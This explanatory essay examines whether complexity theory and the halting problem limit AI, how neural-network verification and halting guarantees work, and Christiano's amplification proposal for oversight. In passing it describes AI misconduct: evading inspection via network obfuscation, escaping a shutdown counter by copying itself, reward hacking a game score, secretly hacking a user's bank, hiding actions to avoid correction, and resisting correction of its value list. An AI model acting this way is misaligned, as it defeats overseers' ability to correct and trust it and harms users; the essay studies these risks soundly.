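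Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that building human-like AI is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer who can collect examples of situations and what people did in them. She has to find a program, within a given length, whose behaviour fits new situations noticeably more often than chance. According to their theorem, no practical method can do this.

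Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, explains how the proof works and where he thinks it fails. The proof starts from a problem that theorists already considered intractable. A source produces questions with yes-or-no answers. Either a short program predicts every answer correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. A machine that could learn from every source would solve the problem, because someone could run it and check whether the program it found beat chance. If the problem is intractable, no such machine can be practical.

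The proof shows that no practical machine can learn from every possible source, including one that scrambles its answers with a cipher. Human behaviour is only one source, and it has a lot of structure. People playing chess, for example, mostly make legal moves. The proof uses no facts about people, and Guerzhoy observes that replacing "human behaviour" with "labels on photographs" would leave the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that no program can learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, although programs have learned to do so. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

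One might try to repair the proof by appealing to universality. A person with a rule book can carry out any program, including one that scrambles answers, so records of human behaviour might contain examples that no machine could learn from. Guerzhoy replies that such a person would need pen and paper. If the records include the written working, learning becomes easier. If not, it becomes impossible for an uninteresting reason, since nobody expects a machine to guess the output of a cipher without seeing its secret key.

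Guerzhoy's objection seems to show that the proof fails, though he doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible. Van Rooij and colleagues could still say that existing AIs, which they call "decoys", don't think like people. But a theorem about human-like thought wouldn't limit what other kinds of program can do. AlphaZero, for example, became far better than people at chess without learning from any human games.

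### Proved limits and believed ones

Anyone who relies on a problem being hard needs to know whether someone has proved that it is hard or experts only believe so. In autumn 2026, AIs showed that experts had been wrong about several such problems.

One of them was multiplication. The method taught at school takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. Faster methods treat the digits as two lists. For 1234 × 5678, a computer first works out the sums of products 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. The first is 1 × 5, the second is 1 × 6 + 2 × 5, and so on. Carrying the tens then gives 7,006,652. Working out the sums is the slow part, and the fast Fourier transform (FFT), a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, makes it much faster. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the best possible method would take about n log n steps, and in 2019 mathematicians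 found one that fast. Most experts thought no method could do better. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method, found by an AI, that needs slightly fewer steps.

*What AI math is like* (2026) calls it "galactic", meaning that its constant factors are so large that it would only be worth using to multiply numbers far bigger than anyone will ever need.

The Fourier transform itself is a better example of a proved limit. In *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, Maier (2026) explains the model that theorists use, the linear circuit. Each gate takes two available values, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and the FFT needs about N log N for N samples. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that about N√(log N) gates are enough, apart from a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of log N. OpenAI's paper also proves that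 no linear circuit can compute the transform with fewer than a constant times N√(log N) gates. Earlier proofs of such limits covered only restricted circuits, such as those whose constants were never larger than 1.

The lower bound applies to a superintelligence too, but it covers only machines that work like linear circuits, and it restricts an AI very little. Maier calculates that the saving over the FFT is at most a factor of √(log N), before constants, which is only four or five for a million samples.

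Experts had also thought a problem was easier than it is. Many were confident that computers could multiply two n × n tables of numbers in barely more than n² steps, which is about how long it takes to write down the answer. OpenAI's AI proved that the true exponent of n is 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was surprised by the answer, and even more surprised that an AI could prove a lower bound above 2. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, once reassured people who work on computationally hard problems that they "need never fear for lack of work".

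The exponential time hypothesis was a still more important belief, and theorists based many other hardness results on it. It concerns a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in the position named. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that finding settings that satisfy every rule takes exponential time in the worst case. Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that beats exponential time, and that Lean checked the proof. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, and he and Paturi joined the group of experts who rewrote it.

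But the new algorithm doesn't help anyone find the settings. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. So arguments that the exponential time hypothesis prevents an AI from doing something have lost their main premise, but the new algorithm hasn't made any AI more powerful. Results about how computing time grows on ever larger problems, whether encouraging or discouraging, are a poor guide to what a machine can do with problems of ordinary size.

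Chess shows the same thing. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved, without relying on any conjecture, that computing perfect play on an n × n board takes exponential time in the worst case. Yet computers have been beating world champions on the ordinary 8 × 8 board since 1997. Most other hardness results, including the one that van Rooij and colleagues use, depend on the unproved belief that P and NP differ. Aaronson now expects a proof of this before long. A proof would confirm many of these limits, but he once wrote, in a passage that Gwern quotes, that the question "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines".

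Computational hardness protects people best in cryptography, because the defender has a key and the attacker doesn't. The theorist who debated Gwern imagined two people with simple devices that only edit and encrypt text. Even a superintelligence might not be able to read their messages without getting hold of a device. But nobody has proved that commonly used ciphers are hard to break, and Aaronson expects AIs to find algorithms that break some of them.

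A one-time pad is a cipher in which two people share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that an eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the message except its length, however much computing power she has. She can still steal the key, bribe the recipient or read the screen over his shoulder, and Gwern notes that intelligence agencies have long preferred to get around ciphers in such ways. People overseeing an AI usually have nothing like a key. Computational limits also hinder them, since checking what a neural network will do can be intractable in the worst case.

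## Does the halting problem prove that AI cannot be made safe?

Some computer scientists argue that checking that a superintelligence is safe is impossible, however much computing power the checkers have, because of the halting problem. This is the problem of telling, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still going after a year may stop the next day. For example, a program could try one set of whole numbers after another, looking for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and stop if it finds one. The program would be only a few lines long, but nobody knew that it would run forever until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s.

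No program can solve the halting problem. Suppose a program, H, could read the text of any program and an input and always correctly print "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to find out what that program does when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H prints "stops", and stops if H prints "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H prints, so H is wrong about D and can't exist.

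Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare H, the hypothetical program that decides whether any given program halts, to a library catalogue that records whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalogue fails for an author who looks up her own book and then does the opposite of what it predicts, but it might still be right about every other book.

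### From halting to harm

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. According to Rice's theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can always tell correctly whether a given program does. For example, no program can always tell whether a given program will ever print the letter X. The theorem doesn't apply to whether a program's text has fewer than a hundred lines, which anyone can settle by counting.

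Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harm. They imagine a checker that reads any program and its input and correctly reports whether running the program will harm people. They then describe a program, HaltHarm, that takes another program T and an input I and does two things:

1. It runs T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. It carries out an instruction called HarmHumans().

HaltHarm reaches its second step only if T stops, so it is harmful exactly when T stops on I. A checker that was right about HaltHarm for every T and I would solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

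An engineer who found HarmHumans() in a program could delete the program without knowing whether T, the code that runs first, ever stops. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a checker that never passes a harmful program and never rejects a harmless one. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever it would do harm and lets it act the rest of the time. Blocking everything would prevent all the harm, but it isn't containment by this definition because it would also block harmless actions.

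The proof so far is about all programs, while people worry about one superintelligence. The paper connects the two through Assumption 2, which is that the superintelligence can simulate a universal machine, its input (the state of the world) can include anything that a universal machine could take as input, and its programming language contains an instruction that harms people. The question is then whether this one program causes harm on a given input. For example, suppose the superintelligence obeys every note it is given, and a note can read "run this program, and when it finishes, release the toxin". No checker can tell, for every possible note, whether the toxin will escape, even though the superintelligence is a single fixed program.

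That argument is valid, but it requires both that the system can run any program and that the harm depends on what the program does. A web browser, for example, runs whatever scripts a page contains, and no method can tell for every script whether it will finish. But the scripts have no instruction for reading the files on a visitor's disk. The browser's makers can therefore promise, without analysing any scripts, that pages won't read those files, provided the browser itself has no flaws, which is a question about one particular program.

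### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Some press reports took the paper to mean that nobody could ever build a safe advanced AI. Within weeks, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers want to know about the program they have written. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Researchers have also proved that an operating system, a far more complicated program, does what its specification requires.

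CSER also rejects Assumption 2. The problems people want a superintelligence to solve are not arbitrary, so its designers could prevent it from running arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper is also a universal machine, but people have reasons for the procedures they choose to follow.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But they think such programs are too weak for what people want from a superintelligence. They say that to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, it would need to be written in a Turing-complete language, have powerful sensors and take in the state of the world.

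The point about the language is weak because nearly all software, including the operating system that researchers verified, is written in Turing-complete languages. These languages let people write programs that nobody can analyse, but don't force them to. The point about sensors and the world is better, since a program that responds to everything its sensors detect is much harder to reason about than a train timetable. But this difficulty is practical and has little to do with the halting problem. CSER accepts this when it adds that complex programs can have unintended consequences and that this is a serious source of risk.

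People can get far with particular programs, but the work quickly becomes harder, as the paper's own comparison with busy beavers shows. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes as many symbols before stopping as any machine with the same number of states can. No program can recognise busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the best known machine with five states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others might have beaten it if they ever stopped. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians settled all the remaining cases and proved that no five-state machine beats the known one. The record six-state machine in the paper runs for more than 10^36,534 steps, so nobody could ever run it long enough to see it stop.

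Other writers have inferred from the same theorems that powerful AI must be unpredictable. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that any sufficiently expressive AI will show undecidable behaviour. But a system that is unpredictable in one respect can still be predictable in another. Nobody knows a shortcut for computing the colour of the millionth cell in Wolfram's Rule 30, but the pattern spreads by at most one cell on each side at every step. If the only danger were a black cell at a certain distance from the pattern, we could calculate the earliest step at which it could appear.

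*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests that students who have proved Rice's theorem look for products whose advertised guarantees would require deciding how arbitrary programs behave. A company's promise to detect every unsafe AI would require this. A precise promise about a single AI might not, although the company would still have to prove that it holds.

### A checker that can answer "unknown"

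The checker that Rice's theorem rules out has to answer "safe" or "unsafe" every time. A crude checker that can also answer "unknown" could start by looking for harmful instructions in a program's text. If there are none, it answers "safe". Otherwise it simulates the program for a billion steps and answers "unsafe" if the program does harm in that time, or "unknown" if it doesn't.

| Program | Harmful? | Answer |
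|---|---|---|
| Prints "hello" and stops | No | safe |
| Counts to ten, then does harm | Yes | unsafe |
| Counts to ten trillion, then does harm | Yes | unknown |
| Looks for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and does harm if it finds one | No | unknown |

This checker is never wrong when it answers "safe" or "unsafe", and its makers can improve it. A longer simulation would deal with the program that counts to ten trillion, and adding Wiles's proof would deal with the one that looks for a counterexample. But they can never eliminate "unknown". Someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own text, does harm if the answer is "safe", and otherwise does nothing. Either "safe" or "unsafe" would be the wrong answer, so a checker that is never wrong must answer "unknown". The program then does nothing, so anyone who follows this reasoning can tell that it is harmless. The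 makers could add the program to a list of exceptions, but the new checker would have to answer "unknown" for a new program of the same kind.

Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case people will have to accept a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. The error rate can be zero if the checker is allowed to answer "don't know" as well as "safe" or "harmful". An operator who runs only the programs marked "safe" will then never run a harmful one, but she won't be able to use some harmless programs.

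Programmers already accept checkers that reject some correct programs. A Java compiler rejects any program if it cannot rule out that a variable might be used before it has a value, even if this would never happen when the program runs. The programmer can usually fix this by rewriting a line or two. Whether AI developers could work the same way depends on how many useful systems they can build in a form that a checker can verify. Rice's theorem does not determine that number, which could be very large or zero.

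### Machines that always stop

Melo and colleagues accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a stated standard. They conclude that engineers should build AIs out of parts with proven properties, rather than train a system and then try to check it. The property they care about most is that the system always stops.

One pass through an ordinary neural network always halts, because it consists of a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. Since the input also has a fixed size, someone could in theory try every possible input and check every output. For black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 dots, that would mean about 10^236 pictures, which is too many to check. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter, in which a separate program called the judge examines each output as the network produces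 it and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless standard reply. The judge only has to assess the outputs the network actually produces, so nobody has to predict what the network will do with inputs it hasn't received.

Loops undo this guarantee. A language model produces one word-piece after another until it produces a marker that ends the text. Because the marker may never come, developers also set a maximum length. But an AI agent is a program that calls the model again and again, acting on each reply, and this outer loop may have no limit. Even a network with layers only four units wide can be Turing-complete if it runs in a loop, according to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026).

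The simplest way to guarantee that an agent halts is to add a counter that shuts it down after a fixed number of steps. A high enough limit takes away almost none of the agent's ability. A computer that takes 10^18 steps a second would need about 30,000 years to take 10^30 steps, so an agent with a limit of 10^30 can finish any task its owners would wait for. This also weakens the claim that restricted programs can't do enough to be useful.

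Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the AI a goal that includes a growing penalty for time. If no achievement is worth more than 1,000 points, and the penalty starts at 1 point and doubles every ten minutes, then after about 100 minutes the penalty would outweigh anything the AI could achieve. But this works only if the AI pursues the goal it was given, which is what the checkers were trying to find out. A counter works whatever the AI's goals are, as long as the AI can't reach the counter or start a copy of itself elsewhere.

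A system that always stops can still do a great deal of damage first. Melo and colleagues state that stopping doesn't make an AI aligned and only makes the question of whether it is aligned decidable. They also want that question to be answerable in practice, so they suggest a limit of about 2^80 steps rather than 2^1,000,000. A computer taking 10^18 steps a second would complete 2^80 steps in two weeks. In contrast, 2^1,000,000 is the number of possible states of a million-bit memory, which is too small to hold a typical photograph.

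### Every finite machine at once

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) argues that the problem remains even though real machines are finite. Gumbau Mezquita grants that people could in principle decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe by searching through everything it can do. But an AI that rewrites itself or moves to new hardware becomes a different system, so he asks for a guarantee that covers all finite systems. He argues that no algorithm can provide this guarantee, based on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

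Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can tell, for every sentence of elementary logic, whether the sentence is true of every finite collection of things. A sentence that is true of every finite group of people, but can be false of an infinite one, is "somebody is at least as tall as everybody else".

His proof also relies on the halting problem. For any program, a logician can write a sentence describing a complete record of the program's run. The record is a table with one row for each step. The top row shows the program starting, each later row follows from the one above by the program's rules, and the last row shows the program stopping. Such a finite table exists exactly when the program stops, so anyone who could tell whether "there is no such table" is true of every finite collection could solve the halting problem.

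Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that can decide, for every sentence, whether it is true of all finite systems, just as Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program. People can still prove particular statements about finite systems of every size. For example, a short proof can show that a sorting program puts lists of any length in order. The developers of a particular AI need a proof about that AI on the computers they use, and a new proof when they change either.

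Gumbau Mezquita also addresses self-modifying AI, proving that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every system whether it will still be safe after its next change. Developers could respond by requiring a proof that each new version is safe before letting it run. He discusses this option and notes that the system has to stand idle during the check and can't make a safe change if the proof would be too long. If it keeps running instead, an unchecked version of the AI operates until the check finishes. These drawbacks are serious for a company in a hurry, but they don't make safe self-modification impossible.

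He also argues that a more capable supervisor wouldn't help, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI too, and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This holds for a supervisor that has to work out everything the AI might do, but one that only checks a proof supplied by the AI can be much simpler, like the kernel of the proof assistant Lean.

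Gumbau Mezquita's warning about testing is more convincing. A system might handle cases 1 to 100 correctly and fail on case 101. By the time the testers add case 101, the system has changed, and it handles 101 but fails on 102. If this continues, the testers see a perfect score every time, but the system is never safe. He doesn't claim that real systems behave like this, which he regards as an empirical question, but no finite set of tests can rule it out, whereas a proof could.

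### How large a network can people verify?

Neural networks are hard to verify even when they have no loops. Many consist of units that multiply each input by a fixed number, add up the results, and output the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such units can encode the puzzle of switches and rules from the exponential time hypothesis. If 1 stands for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down, a unit that computes C − A − B outputs 1 when the switches break the rule "A is up, or B is up, or C is down" and 0 when they don't. A network with one such unit for each rule can add their outputs to count the broken rules. With a few extra units to exclude switches that are halfway up, the network can output 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The puzzle is among the hardest problems in NP, so verifying networks is at least as hard in the worst case.

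Programs that verify networks usually calculate limits on what each unit can output. Take a tiny network with one input x, between 0 and 1. One unit outputs x, another outputs x − 0.5 or 0, whichever is larger, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. Suppose engineers want to prove that the result never exceeds 0.8. The first unit outputs at most 1 and the second at least 0, so the result is at most 1, which is too high a limit to prove the claim. If the verifier divides the range of x into quarters and repeats the calculation for each, the highest limit it finds is 0.75, which completes the proof. With 3,072 inputs, as in a small colour picture, even halving each range would produce 2^3,072 pieces. Good verifiers therefore calculate tighter limits and choose carefully what to divide.

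These verifiers compete every year, and the scoring suits a checker with three answers. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool gets 10 points for correctly proving that a property holds or for finding a counterexample. It gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition and got one wrong, in a set that its own team had designed to expose faulty verifiers. Some of its results were:

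| What the network does | Parameters | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts sentences into two classes | about 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Advises aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Encodes puzzles of switches and rules | up to 35,000 | 100 of 100 |
| Recognises objects, using a small transformer | up to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Recognises objects, using an older design | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

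Four tools solved all of the puzzles, which had up to 100 switches and so up to 2^100 possible settings. When researchers first tried to verify the aircraft networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, each tool had less than two minutes per question, and three of them answered every question.

The largest network had 138 million parameters, but each question about it was only whether slight changes to a single picture, in some cases to one pixel, could make the network misclassify it. The transformers are more relevant to current AI because the language models behind chatbots are also transformers, but a language model with 100 billion parameters would be more than a million times the size of the transformers in the competition. Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer properties held, and nobody found a counterexample. But ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere,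 and the people who set the transformer questions had warned that those questions might not expose a faulty verifier.

How hard a network is to verify depends on how it is built as well as its size. One set of questions came from a program that rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing its behavior. Developers could presumably do the reverse and make their AI easier to verify, but an AI could also use the program's method to avoid inspection. AI can also help with verification. Anthropic's Claude largely built the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months, and Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for Vibecheck.

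In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved a much stronger worst-case result for transformers. They studied a simplified kind of transformer that accepts some texts and rejects others, and showed that deciding whether it accepts any text at all can take memory that grows exponentially with its size. The result doesn't rely on an unproved assumption such as P differing from NP. Part of the reason deciding this can take so much memory is that the shortest text a small transformer accepts can be roughly 2^(2^n) symbols long, where n grows with the transformer's size. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308 symbols.

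Real systems can read only texts of limited length. If developers also limit the length of the reply, finding out whether any prompt makes a model misbehave becomes a problem in NP, provided a program can recognise the misbehaviour. Anyone who finds such a prompt can demonstrate the misbehaviour by running the model, but proving that no such prompt exists is much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 word-pieces, and nobody has a method that would cover them all for a large language model.

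### Proving the right thing

A verifier also needs an exact statement of what to prove. It is easy to state that a picture of a cat should still count as a cat after a slight change in brightness, but much harder to define harm exactly. Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that somebody has written a perfectly reliable set of rules, and they represent harm by a single instruction. Real programs have no such instruction. They print text, transfer money and open valves, and whether these actions harm anyone depends on the circumstances, just as a dose of insulin that saves one patient can kill another.

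The sentence classifiers in the competition show how much a specification can leave out. Their designers had safety in mind. One classifier is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier then categorises the list. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. But the 418 proofs cover only the classifiers, so they don't show that the language model gives similar numbers to every way of asking the same question, or that the chatbot will answer truthfully.

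The same difficulty applies to the judge that Melo and colleagues would place after the network, and they call defining this judge the main obstacle in practice. They mention game-playing AIs that are rewarded for their score and find a way to collect points forever without finishing the game. A judge that checked only the score would approve this behavior.

Alfonseca and colleagues end with an older example that the mathematician Norbert Wiener used to warn about learning machines. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in an accident at work. A verifier could have proved in advance that the plan would deliver the £200. The father would have rejected the plan if he had seen it, but he had not thought to specify that his son should live.

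## Can many small human judgements add up to oversight of a stronger mind?

People are often better at judging a plan than at specifying one, but a superintelligence's plans may be too long or intricate for anyone to judge. Starting in 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed splitting the judging into pieces small enough for one person, and using as many people, or imitations of people, as needed. Since enough clerks following simple rules can carry out any computation, enough sensible people making small judgements might be able to judge any plan.

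### Asking copies of yourself

Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine to consult. In effect, Hugh can ask a copy of himself for help, the copy can ask another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this arrangement HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH".

He gives a small example in *Capability amplification* (2016). Someone has twenty seconds to find out whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, with an assistant who doesn't know either. She asks the assistant three easier questions and works out the answer. Christiano stops there, but the assistant could split up its own questions in the same way:

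| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Which dissolves better in water, salt or sugar? | Sugar, about six times as well |
| 1 | How do people measure that? | By how much dissolves in a fixed amount of water |
| 1 | How much salt dissolves in a litre? | 360 grams |
| 2 | How much salt dissolves in 100 millilitres? | 36 grams |
| 2 | What is ten times 36? | 360 |
| 1 | How much sugar dissolves in a litre? | 2 kilograms |
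| 2 | How much sugar dissolves in 100 millilitres? | 200 grams |
| 2 | What is ten times 200? | 2,000 |

The copy who multiplies 36 by ten doesn't need to know that the question is about salt.

The tree grows fast. If everyone in it asks ten questions, the tenth level needs ten billion people, which is more than are alive. So HCH defines what a good answer would be, and nobody could run it as an office. To get something practical, Christiano would train an AI to stand in for the copies. He calls this iterated amplification. Christiano and Amodei, in *Amplifying AI training*, present it as a way for people to supervise, indirectly, tasks that they can neither do nor judge themselves. It works in rounds:

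1. Train a model to imitate a person answering easy questions alone.
2. Have a person answer harder questions by splitting them up and giving the pieces to copies of the model.
3. Train a new model to produce, in one go, the answers that the person and the copies reached together.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new model.

After ten rounds, the model should answer roughly as a tree ten levels deep would, though each answer took no more than one person and a handful of copies of the model. Mistakes in the imitation also carry over from one round to the next.

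In the first experiments, a short program took the person's place, and the tasks were puzzles such as finding where a card ends up after 64 repeats of the same shuffle. The program split this puzzle into two successive questions: where the card would be after 32 shuffles, and then where a card in that position would be after 32 more.

Christiano compares the method to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which searched through possible moves to improve on its first guess and was then trained to make the better guess without searching. Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, answers that the rules of Go determine who won, which keeps the training directed at better play, whereas a tree of people can rely only on its own opinion to judge whether its answers are improving.

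### Do more people always help?

Christiano's hope resembles Aaronson's point that all computers past a certain threshold can compute the same things. There may be a similar threshold for people, above which a large enough group can become arbitrarily clever and below which adding members soon stops helping. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he thinks people "will eventually converge to good enough answers" to the questions humanity faces, even if each person has little time.

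*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* supports part of this. It models each person as a polynomial-time program, then works out which problems the tree could solve. If the members exchange only short messages, the tree can solve the problems in PSPACE, such as working out who wins a board game of limited length. If they can also pass on pointers, which are notes on where to find something too long to read, the tree can solve every problem that any computer can. The result allows the tree to be any size and assumes that each person carries out a program as a computer would.

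Christiano also looks for obstructions, abilities that no amount of this teamwork can produce. Suppose a brain holds a random yes-or-no verdict on every string of 0s and 1s, but gives each verdict only after hearing the whole string at one digit a second. If the procedure lasts an hour, nobody can get a verdict on a string of more than 3,600 digits. A music critic's taste may be somewhat similar. She can hear a symphony and say whether it works, but a thousand copies of her who each heard one bar might be unable to recover her opinion.

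In Christiano's hardest example, a group of people must write a good textbook on general relativity, but each member has only one day and has never studied calculus. Nobody starting from there can learn relativity in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread over many people, none of whom understood the sentences they were helping to write. Christiano concludes that this "sounds like a hard problem."

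### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky thinks this approach has a worse problem than difficulty. Christiano had described to him a group of people who each live for a day and pass round one another's phone numbers, with no idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's man who answers questions in a language he can't read. He thinks such a group might produce excellent work by running a program that none of its members understands, but their good intentions would then have no effect on the result. He remarks that Searle's man could pass out an order for a Chinese meal without being able to choose a dish he likes. Letting members refuse a step wouldn't help, because they can't tell whether the calculation in front of them serves a good purpose.

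This is a serious objection because Christiano wants two conflicting things from people. Turing's clerk is universal because he follows the rules without discretion, but the people in Christiano's tree are supposed to make it safe by using their discretion. As their pieces of the task get smaller, they have less room to use it and become more like the clerk.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is safe because its parts are safe. He thought groups go wrong when something in them starts to optimise for a bad end, so he would begin with people who aren't doing that and combine them in ways that don't introduce such optimisation.

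Success then depends mostly on how the group splits its questions, and in *Universality and security amplification* Christiano shows how easily this goes wrong. One member asks what the user wants and gets a list of values. Another asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" Although both questions look harmless, the list may be slightly mistaken, and whoever looks for the behaviour that scores highest on it may find that stopping the user from correcting the list scores very well. Christiano later suggested asking what to do *given that* the list is only a best guess about the user's values, which leaves a reason to go back and check. Two careful readers, Wei Dai and William Saunders, had misread the original passage. If so much depends on the wording of one question, the person who chooses it has to understand what the answer is for.

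### Ten words at a time

Christiano makes the pieces small for security. A clever argument or a threat might turn an honest member against the group, and asking ten copies of the same person wouldn't help, since it would work on all ten. He proposes showing each member too little information to contain such an attack.

Christiano estimates that ten people writing a question every 30 seconds could produce about two million a year, and that deliberately searching for dangerous questions would make this as good as testing 100 million (10^8). He would feel fairly safe if members only ever saw questions from a set of that size, and quite unsafe if the set had 10^30.

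Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), converts these figures to 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale picture. He calls a person who sees this little a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and can read as much of the material as time allows.

Saunders also points out that a list of the low-bandwidth overseer's answers to all 10^8 questions, written in advance, could replace her. At a hundred characters an answer, the list would fit on a memory stick. So anyone who doubts that consulting such a list many times could accomplish a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

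The pieces also have to get simpler on the way down the tree. Christiano defines the complexity of a question Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a particular random procedure produces Q. Half the time, this procedure makes up a random question, splits it into N parts and picks one. If a part Q′ could have come from the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

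With N = 16, Q′ is simpler than the original question as long as the original supplies less than 1/32 of the sum, which means that someone who saw only Q′ would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. "When did this happen?" easily meets this condition because it could come from many questions, such as one about the Great Depression or one about the Spanish flu.

Christiano is sure that this definition will need replacing, but any replacement may well share its most awkward feature. A piece counts as simple partly because the person answering it can't tell what it is for, which she would need to know to object.

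Wei Dai, in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), argues that splitting tasks also destroys knowledge. A good translator, for example, knows far more French than she could write down, and she can only use that knowledge on whole sentences. Translated word by word, "il pleut des cordes" becomes "it rains ropes", but it means that it's pouring. Christiano accepts this loss and expects that, after enough splitting, the group will know no French and will have to recommend a dictionary.

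Dai thinks being helpful is like knowing French, in that people can't explain how they do it. They work out what somebody meant by a request, and what that person would hate, by considering the request as a whole. A group that sees only fragments will take requests too literally and won't notice when one is ambiguous. Christiano would let the group learn such things from outside, for example by asking experts. Dai replies that large lessons could corrupt the group, while small ones would leave out what it needed to learn.

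In Dai's example, an AI told to make money secretly hacks into its user's bank because it doesn't know he would object. Christiano regards this as incompetence and thinks an AI could easily learn to avoid it. He worries more about an AI that hides what it did *so that* nobody will correct it. The distinction is useful because people can recover from many honest mistakes, though a large one could still do the user serious harm.

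Saunders ended his essay more nervous about the plan than before. He thinks that with low-bandwidth overseers, people must first work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI then learns that method instead of learning to reason from people. High-bandwidth overseers keep their common sense but remain open to attack. One commenter on Dai's post wondered whether any bandwidth in between would be both safe and competent enough, and nobody in the discussion could answer.

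### Knowing whatever the AI knows

If a group can run a program that none of its members understands, being able to compute what an AI computes is too weak a standard for overseers. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano proposed a stricter standard called ascription universality, which roughly requires the overseer to know everything the overseen program could reasonably be said to believe.

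The overseer's beliefs are what it answers when asked. The program may be dishonest or unable to talk, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from its behaviour. For instance, we might conclude from a chess program's moves that it expects Black to win.

He then needs a way to say that one set of beliefs is better informed than another. Let E₁ stand for the overseer's estimates, E₂ for the program's, and E for those of a person deciding whether to trust the overseer. The overseer passes if

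E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

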